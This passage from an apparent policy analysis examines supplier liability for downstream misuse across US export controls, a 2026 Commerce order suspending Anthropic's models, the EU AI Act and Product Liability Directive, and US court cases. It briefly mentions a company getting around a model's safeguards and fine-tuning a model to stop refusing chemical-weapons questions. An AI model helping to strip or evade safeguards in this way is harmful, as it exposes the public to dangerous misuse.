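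BIS can also send a company an "is informed" letter, telling it that particular exports need a licence, so that the company can't claim ignorance afterwards. In August 2022, for example, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its A100 and H100 chips to China, about six weeks before publishing general rules on such chips. A letter is fast, and BIS doesn't have to consult the public first. But it binds only the company that receives it, so a competitor can go on selling a similar product.

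For an unlicensed export, BIS can impose a civil penalty of roughly $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. It generally doesn't have to prove that the exporter meant to break the law, although some licence requirements apply only if the exporter knew about the buyer or the use. Wilful violations are crimes. BIS can also ban a company from exporting, which for many technology companies would be worse than a fine.

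### Cadence and Seagate

In July 2025 Cadence Design Systems, a Californian company that makes chip design tools, agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million in criminal and civil penalties for selling to the National University of Defense Technology, a Chinese military university. BIS had put the university on the Entity List in February 2015 because it believed the university's supercomputers supported work on nuclear weapons. Between 2015 and 2020 Cadence made 56 sales, worth about $45 million, to Central South CAD Center, an alias for the university.

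Some of Cadence's staff in China knew this. In May 2015 the head of sales there told colleagues to use the alias in English and to write the university's name only in Chinese characters, because the subject was too sensitive. Employees hid the customer's identity from the company's export-compliance staff. What employees know is generally attributed to their company, so the compliance department's ignorance was a weak defence.

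The disk-drive maker Seagate knew that its customer was the Chinese company Huawei. In April 2023 it agreed to pay $300 million over sales to Huawei of more than 7.4 million drives, worth over $1.1 billion. Huawei was already on the Entity List when BIS extended the restrictions in August 2020 to many foreign-made products that depended on American technology or equipment. Seagate's two main competitors stopped supplying Huawei, but Seagate continued for another year. BIS said Seagate had wrongly examined only the last stage of its manufacturing process when it decided that the rule did not apply. Seagate said it had believed at the time that its sales were legal.

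Cadence paid about three times the value of its sales, and Seagate paid about 27% of its revenue from Huawei. Both penalties were proportionally larger than the 16% or less that Nuvei paid for its work with a tech-support scam. A company that weighs an export penalty against the profit on a sale therefore has more reason to refuse the sale, at least if it expects to be caught.

Unlike a card network's fine for a merchant's fraud, these penalties punish the supplier's own conduct. The customer's identity made the sale unlawful without a licence, so BIS did not have to show that the university or Huawei had used the products to harm anyone.

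Export law comes closer to a true upstream penalty when it punishes a company for aiding someone else's violation. Under guidance that accompanied a January 2025 rule on AI, a cloud company could be guilty of aiding and abetting if it helped a customer train a model that the customer then exported without a required licence, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). The guidance advised cloud companies to ask customers about their export plans. The government never enforced the rule and has formally rescinded it, but the general ban on aiding an export violation predates it and remains in force.

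### Renting chips instead of buying them

Until November 2026, Chinese companies that could not buy advanced American chips could often use them remotely, through data centres in third countries that could import them. This was possible because BIS had advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

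One such arrangement came to light in September. The British cloud company Nscale had supplied Spring, a Singaporean company, with more than 2,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in a Norwegian data centre. Morales (2026), in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*, reported that Spring is a subsidiary of ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, and provided 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025. Nscale's filings for an American stock-market listing did not mention ByteDance directly. To find ByteDance, a chip seller would have had to look beyond both its own British customer and that customer's Singaporean client.

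The new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19. It requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips if the party doing so has "knowledge" that they are destined for a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will directly or indirectly give certain companies access to a significant volume of computing power. These companies are headquartered, or have an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

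"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H100 performs about 1,980 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800, and about 760 of them reach the threshold. The newer B200 scores about 36,000, so about 330 are enough. Spring's 2,000 B200s would be about six times the threshold. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the threshold also applies across data centres that are networked to work as one, so an operator can't avoid the rule just by dividing the chips between buildings.

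The rule divides responsibility according to when the prohibited access begins:

| Situation | Who needs a licence |
|---|---|
| The exporter knows, when it ships the chips, that the data centre will provide such access | The exporter |
| The data centre starts providing such access after it has the chips | The owner or operator of the data centre, or another party making the transfer |
| The data centre was already providing such access before November 19, 2026 | The data centre, within 90 days (by February 17, 2027), or it faces "future export restrictions" |
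| The customer uses the chips for a commercial recommender system, such as one that suggests products or videos | Nobody, under this control |

The exemption in the last row could matter a great deal to ByteDance, whose main product recommends videos. It also means that the data centre has to know both who the customer's parent company is and whether the chips are ranking videos or training a new AI model. A customer could switch from one use to the other without telling the data centre.

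After the sale, responsibility moves to the company that can still control the customer's access. A chip maker may have no practical way to stop a data centre from taking on a new tenant two years later, but the data centre can refuse the tenant. A provider of hosted AI models is in much the same position as the data centre. A provider of open weights is more like the chip maker, except that there may be no operator in between to take over the duty.

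The rule also requires chip exporters, data centres and foreign chip manufacturers to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including on indirect ownership. This goes further than BIS's general guidance, under which a seller that sees no red flags can usually rely on what its customers say. In the ByteDance case, the rule would require tracing Spring's ownership even if nobody at Nscale had noticed anything suspicious.

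Nvidia had started to restrict its cloud partners shortly before the rule appeared. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) described on November 9 a quota that required 51% of their business to be non-Chinese. This is a much cruder test than the one in the rule. A large data centre could meet the quota and still rent Chinese companies many times the rule's threshold, while a small one that rented all of its 300 B200s to a Chinese company would break the quota but stay below the threshold.

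For some transactions, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) no longer relies on what the supplier knows. Chip factories make chips that other companies design, and they can't always tell what a chip is for. Under BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a factory must presume that certain advanced chips are meant for data centres, and therefore restricted, until it can show otherwise. The presumption doesn't apply if BIS has approved or authorised the designer. The November rule leaves the factory fewer ways to rebut the presumption when the designer or its parent company is in a restricted country. The presumption makes enforcement easier, but the designer of a harmless chip may lose its manufacturer because it can't prove what the chip is for.

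The November rule also requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers likely routes for smuggling. Shipments to companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter reports the sales. Shipments to a Brazilian cloud company still need a licence, even if the company is honest and checks its customers carefully.

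The rule is too new for anyone to know how well it works. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's statements about the legality of earlier rentals contestable. The public can comment on the rule until January 19, 2027.

### The order to Anthropic

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same AI model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations. Both were unusually good at finding flaws in software, which helps people who defend computer systems as well as those who attack them.

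At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter signed by Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce. It required a licence before any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could use either model. Export law already treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, known as a deemed export. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. It did not affect Anthropic's other models.

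The order applied immediately. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". It therefore shut off both models for everyone, including Americans, that night.

The June 2026 order imposed a licence requirement and did not punish Anthropic for a customer's violation. Commerce did not fine Anthropic, and would have had grounds for a penalty only if Anthropic had kept serving foreigners without a licence. The letter warned of criminal and civil penalties in that case, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*.

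The government and Anthropic gave different accounts of why the order was necessary. An administration official told Axios that another company had found a way around the safeguards, which alarmed the administration. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) identifies the company as Amazon. The official also said that the administration had tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. Axios' *Scoop: Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* reported that the models would have to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, which might take a few weeks.

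In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic replied that the weakness was narrow. It said the demonstration it had seen uncovered only a few minor software flaws, which were already known and which other companies' public models could also find. It argued that no AI company could make safeguards perfect, and that applying a general standard of recalling models over weaknesses of this size would stop nearly all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

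The two sides disagreed mainly about how serious a weakness must be before the government intervenes, and less about what had happened. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic. The government did not publish its evidence, and Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in getting its product back, so outsiders had little reliable information. The official's remark about strengthening the government's defences suggests that officials were worried about the models' general capabilities as well as this weakness.

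On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter allowing "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. The list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Foreign employees of these organizations and of Anthropic could also use it. Fable 5, the public version, stayed offline.

On June 30 Commerce withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quoted a post in which Lutnick referred to a new evaluation of "the diversion risks", the danger that the models would reach prohibited users. Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. *US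 lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that Lutnick also said Commerce could bring the restrictions back if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

Those commitments resemble a duty to supervise customers, but Congress did not pass them and no regulator consulted the public about them. They were backed by the threat of a renewed ban on the product, rather than a fine proportionate to the failure. That same month, OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model to selected partners because the government asked it to, and no letter was needed.

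### Whether the order was legal

Commerce relied on two provisions. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it place interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations lets BIS require a licence for specific exports if there is an unacceptable risk that they will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Both are broad, and Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported abilities gave the government some factual basis for seeing a risk. But the law firm raises several doubts:

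- **Remote access.** Anthropic's customers never received a copy of the model. They sent requests to it and got answers back. BIS had said in three published opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software remotely in this way is not an export. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that its supporters thought it lacked that power.
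- **What counts as technology.** The regulations define technology as information required to develop, produce or use some other item. The letter did not say what that other item was. The January 2025 rule had covered the numerical weights that make up a model, but BIS had never before treated the model itself as controlled technology.
- **The countries covered.** The provision on military intelligence concerns particular countries, whereas the letter covered foreigners of every nationality.

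The doubt about remote access seems the most serious, because companies had relied on BIS's opinions for years. The bill is weaker evidence, since legislators sometimes pass a law just to settle an argument. A wide ban also has some merit, because a Chinese intelligence agency could easily open an account through a company in another country. But that risk hardly explains why the order had to cover Anthropic's own British or Canadian engineers, whom the company could identify.

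In November Commerce took a legally safer route with a rule on data centres that attaches the licence requirement to chips, which somebody has to ship or transfer. Wiley reads the rule as narrowing the old position on remote access without overturning it. The same rule abolished the export category for model weights that the January 2025 rule had created. AI developers therefore have no published standard for which models need a licence, but they know that Commerce has sent such a letter once.

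On June 23, Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that builds software for lawyers on Anthropic's models, sued the government over the order. The company is American, but some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada. It called the harm from the shutdown "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). It asked the court to cancel the order, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act and other laws, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026).

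Commerce withdrew the order a week later, which restored Legion's access but did not settle whether the order had been lawful. Courts normally dismiss a case as moot when there is no longer an order to cancel, although Legion could argue that Commerce had kept open the option of doing the same thing again.

### Excluding people the provider can't identify

The shutdown is still useful evidence about upstream penalties, because some such penalties would also require a provider to exclude a group of users it can't reliably identify. Anthropic could close the models to everyone within hours, but not to foreigners alone.

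An IP address shows only roughly where someone is, and it doesn't show their citizenship. Even a passport may not be enough to tell whether someone is a "foreign person" under the export regulations, because the term excludes permanent residents of the United States. A French engineer in Boston may or may not need a licence, depending on her immigration status.

The problem is worse when a deployer stands between the provider and the users. Suppose the honest debt charity runs its chat service on Fable 5. Anthropic knows the charity but not the people who talk to its chatbot, and the charity knows about their debts but has probably never asked about their citizenship. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned businesses that such an order covers any internal tool, autonomous agent or other system that sends requests to the model,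 as well as people who log in directly. Legion was an American company with foreign staff, so checking who owned it wouldn't have helped.

A rough calculation shows why a provider would shut out everyone. Suppose it earns $200 a month from each user and would pay $300,000 for serving a foreign person without a licence. If Commerce caught every violation, serving a user for a month would be worth the risk only if the chance that they were foreign was below 1 in 1,500. Commerce would be unlikely to seek the maximum penalty for each of millions of users, but even with a $2,000 penalty, the provider would have to be more than 90% sure that the user was American.

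If the penalty had depended on knowledge, Anthropic could have followed the usual guidance on red flags and kept serving customers who gave it no reason to think they were foreign. Some foreigners would have got through, which Commerce evidently thought too dangerous in June. Five months later it accepted that risk for rented chips. A data centre has a few large customers and can investigate who owns them, so a duty based on knowledge and due diligence can catch most of the important cases there. The same duty would catch far fewer among hundreds of millions of individual users.

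Reddie suggests that shutting down completely may also have served Anthropic politically, by showing every customer how disruptive the order was. If so, a provider has to block somewhat less than Anthropic did. With more notice, Anthropic could have asked customers for proof of their status and readmitted those who supplied it, but it had only a few hours and faced criminal penalties for mistakes.

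In the partial reopening on June 26, Commerce approved organisations by name and gave access to all their employees, whatever their nationality, which left each organisation to control its own staff. This was a kind of tiered liability, and it was practical for a hundred or so large companies and agencies. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that had been testing the models when it lost access, would not have belonged on a list of American partners because it was foreign. Small businesses and individuals had to wait for Fable 5.

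An order like this also works only on hosted models. Reddie points out that models with openly published weights have escaped export restrictions because nobody can contain them once they are released. Some European lawmakers described Washington's power over Anthropic's models as a "kill switch" and argued that the EU needed its own AI. A foreign business that fears another letter has a similar reason to build on a downloaded model, even if it is somewhat weaker.

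## European Union: separate duties for each layer, and liability for components

The EU can also force a foundation model off its market, but it has set out in advance what each company in the supply chain must do. Its AI Act of 2024 gives model providers one set of duties and the businesses that build on their models another. A model provider faces a fine under the Act only for breaking its own duties. But under the EU's new product liability law, which applies from December 9, 2026, an injured person can claim the whole loss from the model provider if a fault in the model makes a deployer's product dangerous.

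### Three roles under the AI Act

In the AI Act's definitions, reprinted in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), "provider" covers two kinds of company. A model provider develops a general-purpose AI model, the Act's term for a foundation model. A system provider develops a finished product, such as a chatbot, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. A "deployer" under the Act is a person or organisation that uses an AI system professionally.

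A debt charity that builds a chat service on a hosted model is therefore a system provider. If it buys a finished chatbot from a software company, it is only a deployer in the Act's sense. In both cases, it is a deployer in the wider sense used so far. To distinguish the two meanings, the table uses "professional user" for the Act's deployer.

| Role under the Act | Example | Main duties | Maximum fine |
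|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The company that trained the charity's model | Documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content; risk assessment and mitigation for the most capable models | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover |
| System provider | The charity, if it built the chatbot | Making clear to people that they are talking to AI; risk management and technical documentation for high-risk systems | €15 million or 3%; €35 million or 7% for a prohibited practice |
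| Professional user | The charity, if it bought the chatbot | Human oversight and six months of logs for high-risk systems | Same as for system providers |

The maximum fine is normally the higher of the two figures, but for small companies it is the lower. The debt firm's chatbot posed as a team of advisers, so the firm, as a system provider, would break the rule on telling people that they are talking to AI. With $400,000 in annual turnover, it could be fined at most $12,000 for that breach. National law governs the fraud itself.

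*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed most of the rules on high-risk systems but not the duties of model providers. The postponed rules now apply from December 2, 2027 to systems used in sensitive areas such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to those in regulated products such as medical devices. For now, the EU has a safety floor for the most capable models but not for most high-risk systems. In Laufer and colleagues' game, a floor for the provider alone never reduced safety.

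### What a model provider owes

Every model provider must prepare technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of what it trained the model on, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. It must also give the businesses that build on its model the information they need to meet their own duties. The Act relaxes some of these duties for models with open weights. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) describes how a company that builds recruitment software uses the model's documentation to assess the risks, then writes instructions for the employers who buy the software. If the documentation omits a known weakness, both the company and the employers may miss it.

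Providers of models with "systemic risk" have additional duties. The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The provider must test whether the model can be made to misbehave, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against attackers.

Model providers' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission, the EU's executive, could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now inspect models, restrict access to the market and impose fines, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). In September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman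 told AI companies to "get their house in order" and said that it could recall models in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

高 (2026) explains in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that businesses that build on a model can now complain to the Commission if they think the provider's documentation or security falls short. National governments, which supervise most system providers and professional users, have been slower. By March 2026 only eight of the 27 had told the Commission which authority would be its point of contact.

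### When a deployer becomes a provider

A business that turns somebody else's AI system into a high-risk one takes over the system provider's duties. The original provider must still cooperate, for instance by handing over documentation, describing known failures and giving access for testing. It can avoid this obligation by stating clearly that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one. Providers could come to do this routinely, since adding a sentence to their standard terms is easier than helping every customer.

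A company that supplies a model for a high-risk system must also agree in writing on what information and technical access it will provide. The 2026 amendments introduced fines for breaching these cooperation duties, but the duties don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

Under guidelines the European Commission issued in 2025, a business that modifies a model generally becomes a model provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The Commission's *General FAQ* says the guidelines are meant to spare the vast majority of developers who build on existing models. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

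Computing power is a poor measure of danger. Under this test, a company that used a lot of computing power to improve a model's Finnish might become a model provider, while a customer who trained the model to stop refusing questions about chemical weapons would not, because that takes only a tiny fraction of the original computing power. Hacker and Holweg's *The regulation of fine-tuning* proposes combining a computing threshold with an assessment of whether the change adds or increases risks. That would cover the chemical weapons example, but it would also require many small businesses to judge risks in a model they didn't build.

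### Whether a model provider answers for its deployers

The European Commission's *Article 101*, as now in force, lets the Commission fine a model provider that "intentionally or negligently" broke the Act's rules or obstructed the Commission. It can fine a provider for missing documentation even if all the provider's customers behaved well, but it can't fine a provider that met its duties just because a customer committed fraud. These fines are therefore not penalties for deployers' conduct, although fines for breaching the duty to reduce systemic risk come close.

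Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* shows that this duty covers risks from the "use" of a model as well as from its development. If a deployer used a powerful model to break into hospital computers, the Commission would ask whether the provider had tested for this danger and taken adequate steps against it. If it had, the provider broke no rule, even though the attack succeeded. If it had not, the Commission could have fined it even before the attack. The market access rule for brokers works the same way.

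The duty is also limited to a few kinds of harm. *Article 55* on artificialintelligenceact.eu defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and can spread widely through the supply chain. The debt firm's fraud would not qualify, because it didn't need an advanced model. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) find in *Regulating AI Agents* that malicious misuse receives relatively little attention in the Act. A voluntary code of practice for model providers requires much more, and the Commission must take a provider's commitments under it into account when setting a fine.

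Since December 2, 2026, the Act has also banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban applies to providers of systems built for this purpose. It also applies to providers of other systems if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks reasonable safeguards against foreseeable misuse. The safeguards must also correct observed or reported misuse. Breaking the ban carries the Act's highest fine, the one for prohibited practices, which Bureau of AI's *EU AI Act Fines* gives as €35 million or 7% of turnover.

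This rule comes closest of any in the Act to making a company answer for its users. It resembles liability for failure to supervise, because a company with good safeguards isn't liable when a determined user gets around them. But a regulator could prove a breach by testing the system, without finding a user who had misused it. The ban applies to AI systems, not to models on their own. If a deployer uses a hosted image model to build an app that undresses people in photographs, the ban applies to the deployer. It probably doesn't apply to the model provider unless the provider also offers its own finished image generator.

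### The new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, gives injured people a right to compensation. It replaces rules from 1985 and covers products that first reach the EU market on or after December 9, 2026.

The directive now counts software as a product. DataGuidance's *EU* notes that the preamble treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer, and a chart by the privacy professionals' association IAPP (2024) counts software supplied as an online service among the products covered. A hosted model that a deployer builds into its product is therefore likely to count as a component. The directive exempts free and open-source software that its developer supplies non-commercially, but a business that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for the software's faults.

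Liability is strict, but the claimant must still show that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused the harm. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and will presume a defect if it refuses. If the technology makes the defect or its link to the harm excessively difficult to prove, the court will presume it once the claimant shows that it is likely. The company can try to rebut these presumptions.

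The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property and data, but not property used exclusively for work or data used professionally. An injured person can claim resulting losses such as lost wages. The directive does not cover purely financial losses, so the debt firm's clients could not use it to recover their $400,000, even if the model had been faulty.

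No contract can limit what a company owes an injured person under the directive. Within the limits of national law, companies can still agree among themselves who will bear the cost, so an indemnity from a solvent deployer could protect the provider.

### A flawed model and a misused one

Suppose a company sells an app that translates medicine labels for travellers. The app uses a hosted model that sometimes drops the decimal comma used in many European countries, so "2,5 ml" becomes "25 ml". A child receives ten times the right dose, and the losses come to €60,000, but the app company has only €20,000.

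The family can sue the app company as the manufacturer of the product and the model provider as the manufacturer of a defective component. Each is liable for the whole loss, so the family can collect all €60,000 from the provider. The provider may then recover up to €20,000 from the app company, depending on national law. If it recovers the full €20,000, it bears the remaining €40,000, which is the residual liability that Hay and Spier recommend.

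The provider owes the family the same amount even if the app company was also at fault, for example by ignoring earlier complaints. To that extent, the provider pays for its deployer's carelessness, but only because its own component was defective.

The provider could argue that a general-purpose model that makes occasional mistakes isn't defective, particularly if its documentation warned against using it for doses. It could also try to show that the app's design was to blame, for example because it blurred photographs before sending them. Hacker and Holweg suggest keeping a copy of the original model and testing whether it makes the same mistake. If it doesn't, the deployer is probably at fault. But the same model can give different answers to the same question, so one correct answer would prove little.

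Suppose a company sells slimming pills that contain a dangerous stimulant. It uses a model to answer customers' questions and tells the model that the pills contain only green tea. A customer with a heart condition asks whether the pills are safe, is reassured, takes them and falls seriously ill. The pill company is liable, but the model provider probably isn't, because its model worked properly and a component maker is exempt if the defect comes from the design of the finished product. If the pill company is bankrupt, the customer may get no compensation.

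The answer might change if the company had told the model about the stimulant and asked it to hide the danger. The customer could argue that such misuse is foreseeable and that a model without safeguards against it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. If a court agreed, the company's deceit would not reduce what the provider owed. Courts could therefore make providers pay for some deliberate wrongs by their deployers under a directive written for faulty products.

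### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the Commission proposed another law, the AI Liability Directive, which might have helped people with other kinds of loss by making it easier to sue over AI under national rules on fault. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that a company's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

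The debt firm's clients must therefore rely on national law, which varies by country. But the proposal would have done little to help them recover money from the model provider, because they would still have had to show that the provider was at fault.

### Responsibility divided among many companies

Gardhouse and colleagues mainly criticize the Act for dividing responsibility among many companies and relying on them to tell each other what they need to know. They call this the "many hands" problem and argue that AI agents make it worse. If the debt charity's agent emailed a client's bank details to the wrong creditor, the cause could be the model, the charity's instructions or the email software, and each party might have met its own duties. Supervision would also be divided, with the Commission responsible for the model provider and a national authority for the charity.

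Teichmann defends dividing the duties, arguing that each company should be responsible for what it can control and foresee. A model provider controls the training and can anticipate general weaknesses, while the charity decides who uses the agent and whether an employee checks its emails. Hacker and Holweg would have the provider test the model under general conditions and the customer test it in the setting where people will use it.

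This is a good reason to give the companies different duties, but it doesn't settle who pays when something goes wrong between them. The Product Liability Directive partly settles this, because an injured person can claim the full amount from any company that is liable. The directive doesn't cover people who have lost only money.

The division of duties also depends on each company trying to do its part, and the debt firm would not have tried. The Act has no general rule requiring a model provider to check who its customers are or to close an account after complaints of fraud.

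## United States: court cases, agency action and the bills of 2025 and 2026

The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act, and Congress has not decided who should pay when a deployer breaks the law with somebody else's model. So courts apply general rules about businesses whose products or services help a wrongdoer. Between 2023 and 2026 the Supreme Court decided three cases on such rules, all in the supplier's favor.

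### When a supplier knows that some customers offend

In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the family of a victim sued Twitter, Facebook and Google after a gunman killed 39 people for Islamic State at an Istanbul nightclub. The family argued that the companies knew the group used their services to recruit and had done too little to remove its members. Federal law allows victims to sue anyone who aids a terrorist attack by "knowingly providing substantial assistance". The Supreme Court unanimously held that this requires conscious participation in the wrong, with the aim of helping it succeed. The companies had treated Islamic State's members like other users, and failing to remove them was not enough to make the companies liable. The Court left open the possibility that a supplier could be liable for providing a routine service in an unusual way or selling unusually dangerous goods to terrorists.

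In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), Mexico accused American gun makers of knowingly supplying dealers who sold to traffickers. A 2005 statute protects gun makers from most lawsuits over crimes committed with their guns, but not if they knowingly broke the law or helped someone else break it. The Court again ruled unanimously for the suppliers. Mexico had not identified particular illegal sales that the makers had helped with, and the makers mostly sold to distributors, not dealers. Justice Kagan contrasted the gun makers with a mail-order drug company from a 1943 case, which had sold a small-town doctor far more morphine than his patients could have needed and had encouraged him to buy more.

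*Cox v. Sony* (2026) is closer to hosted AI, because the supplier knew which accounts were being misused. Record companies had sent Cox, an internet provider, more than 160,000 notices about subscribers who were sharing music illegally. Cox kept serving many of them, and in 2019 a jury awarded the record companies $1 billion. In March 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for Cox, holding that a company that keeps serving customers it knows infringe copyright is not liable for contributing to the infringement unless it intended its service to be used that way. The copyright owner can prove intent by showing that the company encouraged infringement or offered a service tailored to it.

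Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the test was too narrow. She warned that it would leave internet providers little reason to use the safe harbour Congress had created for companies that cut off repeat infringers. AI providers could likewise have little reason to use a safe harbour if they would not face liability without it.

If courts applied the *Cox* test to the debt firm, its model provider would owe nothing, even if it had ignored a complaint received after the first 300 payments. But each decision interpreted a particular area of federal law, and fraud victims usually sue under state law. In California, for example, a business can be liable for aiding a fraud if it actually knew about the fraud and substantially helped it. Legislators can also choose a stricter rule, and the FTC already holds payment processors responsible for fraud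 they should have known about.

*Cox* also left vicarious liability, a separate copyright theory, unchanged. Under that theory, a company can be liable if it could have supervised the infringer and profited directly from the infringement. An appeals court had rejected that claim because Cox's subscribers paid a flat fee whether or not they infringed. Many model providers charge by usage, so they earn more when a customer generates more infringing material. Copyright owners may argue that this is a direct profit.

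### Google and Character.AI

Character Technologies ran Character.AI, a service where people chatted with invented characters. In February 2024 Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida who had become attached to one of the characters, died by suicide. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google that October.

Garcia sued Google, which did not run the service, mainly as a supplier. The founders had worked on the underlying technology at Google, and Google's cloud business supplied computing power to their new company. In August 2024 Google rehired them and licensed the company's technology. Google replied that the two companies were separate and that it had not designed or managed the app.

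In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, who had to assume that the allegations were true, let two theories of liability proceed against Google. The first was product liability as a component maker, because Garcia had plausibly alleged that Google took a substantial part in integrating its models into the product. The second was aiding and abetting, because Google's internal warnings about the technology suggested that it knew of the danger, and its computing services could count as substantial help. In January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle, so neither theory reached a trial or an appeal.

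UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* cites *Garcia* as a sign that courts are beginning to treat AI systems as products. The case is weaker evidence that a typical model provider would be liable for its deployers' products. Few providers have employed a deployer's founders and later rehired them, and a provider that sells access through a web form doesn't help integrate its model into deployers' products. Like the Visa case, *Garcia* poses the greatest legal risk to suppliers that work closely with a particular customer.

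Lawsuits such as *Raine v. OpenAI*, in which parents blame ChatGPT for their son's suicide, concern a company's own chatbot and involve no deployer.

### The order against Rytr

Rytr, a deployer with its own customers, sold an AI writing tool built on OpenAI's models. In September 2024 the FTC alleged that the tool's feature for writing reviews and testimonials added specific details that customers had never supplied, and that some customers had generated thousands of reviews with it. The commissioners voted three to two to charge Rytr with giving others the means to deceive consumers and with an unfair practice. They did not accuse OpenAI of anything. Rytr settled, and the final order that December barred it from selling any service for generating reviews.

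Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and now the chairman, dissented, arguing that the feature had legitimate uses and that the FTC was punishing Rytr because somebody might misuse it. In December 2025 the FTC set the order aside, concluding that the complaint had not shown a violation and that the order burdened AI innovation. The Trump administration had told the FTC in its AI Action Plan to look for such cases.

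Ferguson had a good point about the ban, since a customer can use a draft review honestly by correcting it before posting. But the subscribers who generated thousands of reviews looked more like the doctor with too much morphine. The FTC could have brought a narrower case about how Rytr responded when it saw those accounts, and ordered it to investigate unusually high volumes of reviews. Such a case would also have fitted the knowledge test that Ferguson later set out for payment processors.

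### Mobley v. Workday

Workday sells software that employers use to handle job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through it and got none. In 2023 he sued Workday, but not the employers, claiming that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

Federal employment law applies to employers and their agents. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin held that Workday could be an agent because employers had allegedly delegated to it the job of rejecting or advancing candidates. Mobley, the plaintiff, received one rejection in the middle of the night, less than an hour after he applied. Lin distinguished Workday's software from a spreadsheet or an email program, which an employer might use to sort applicants but which takes no part in the decision.

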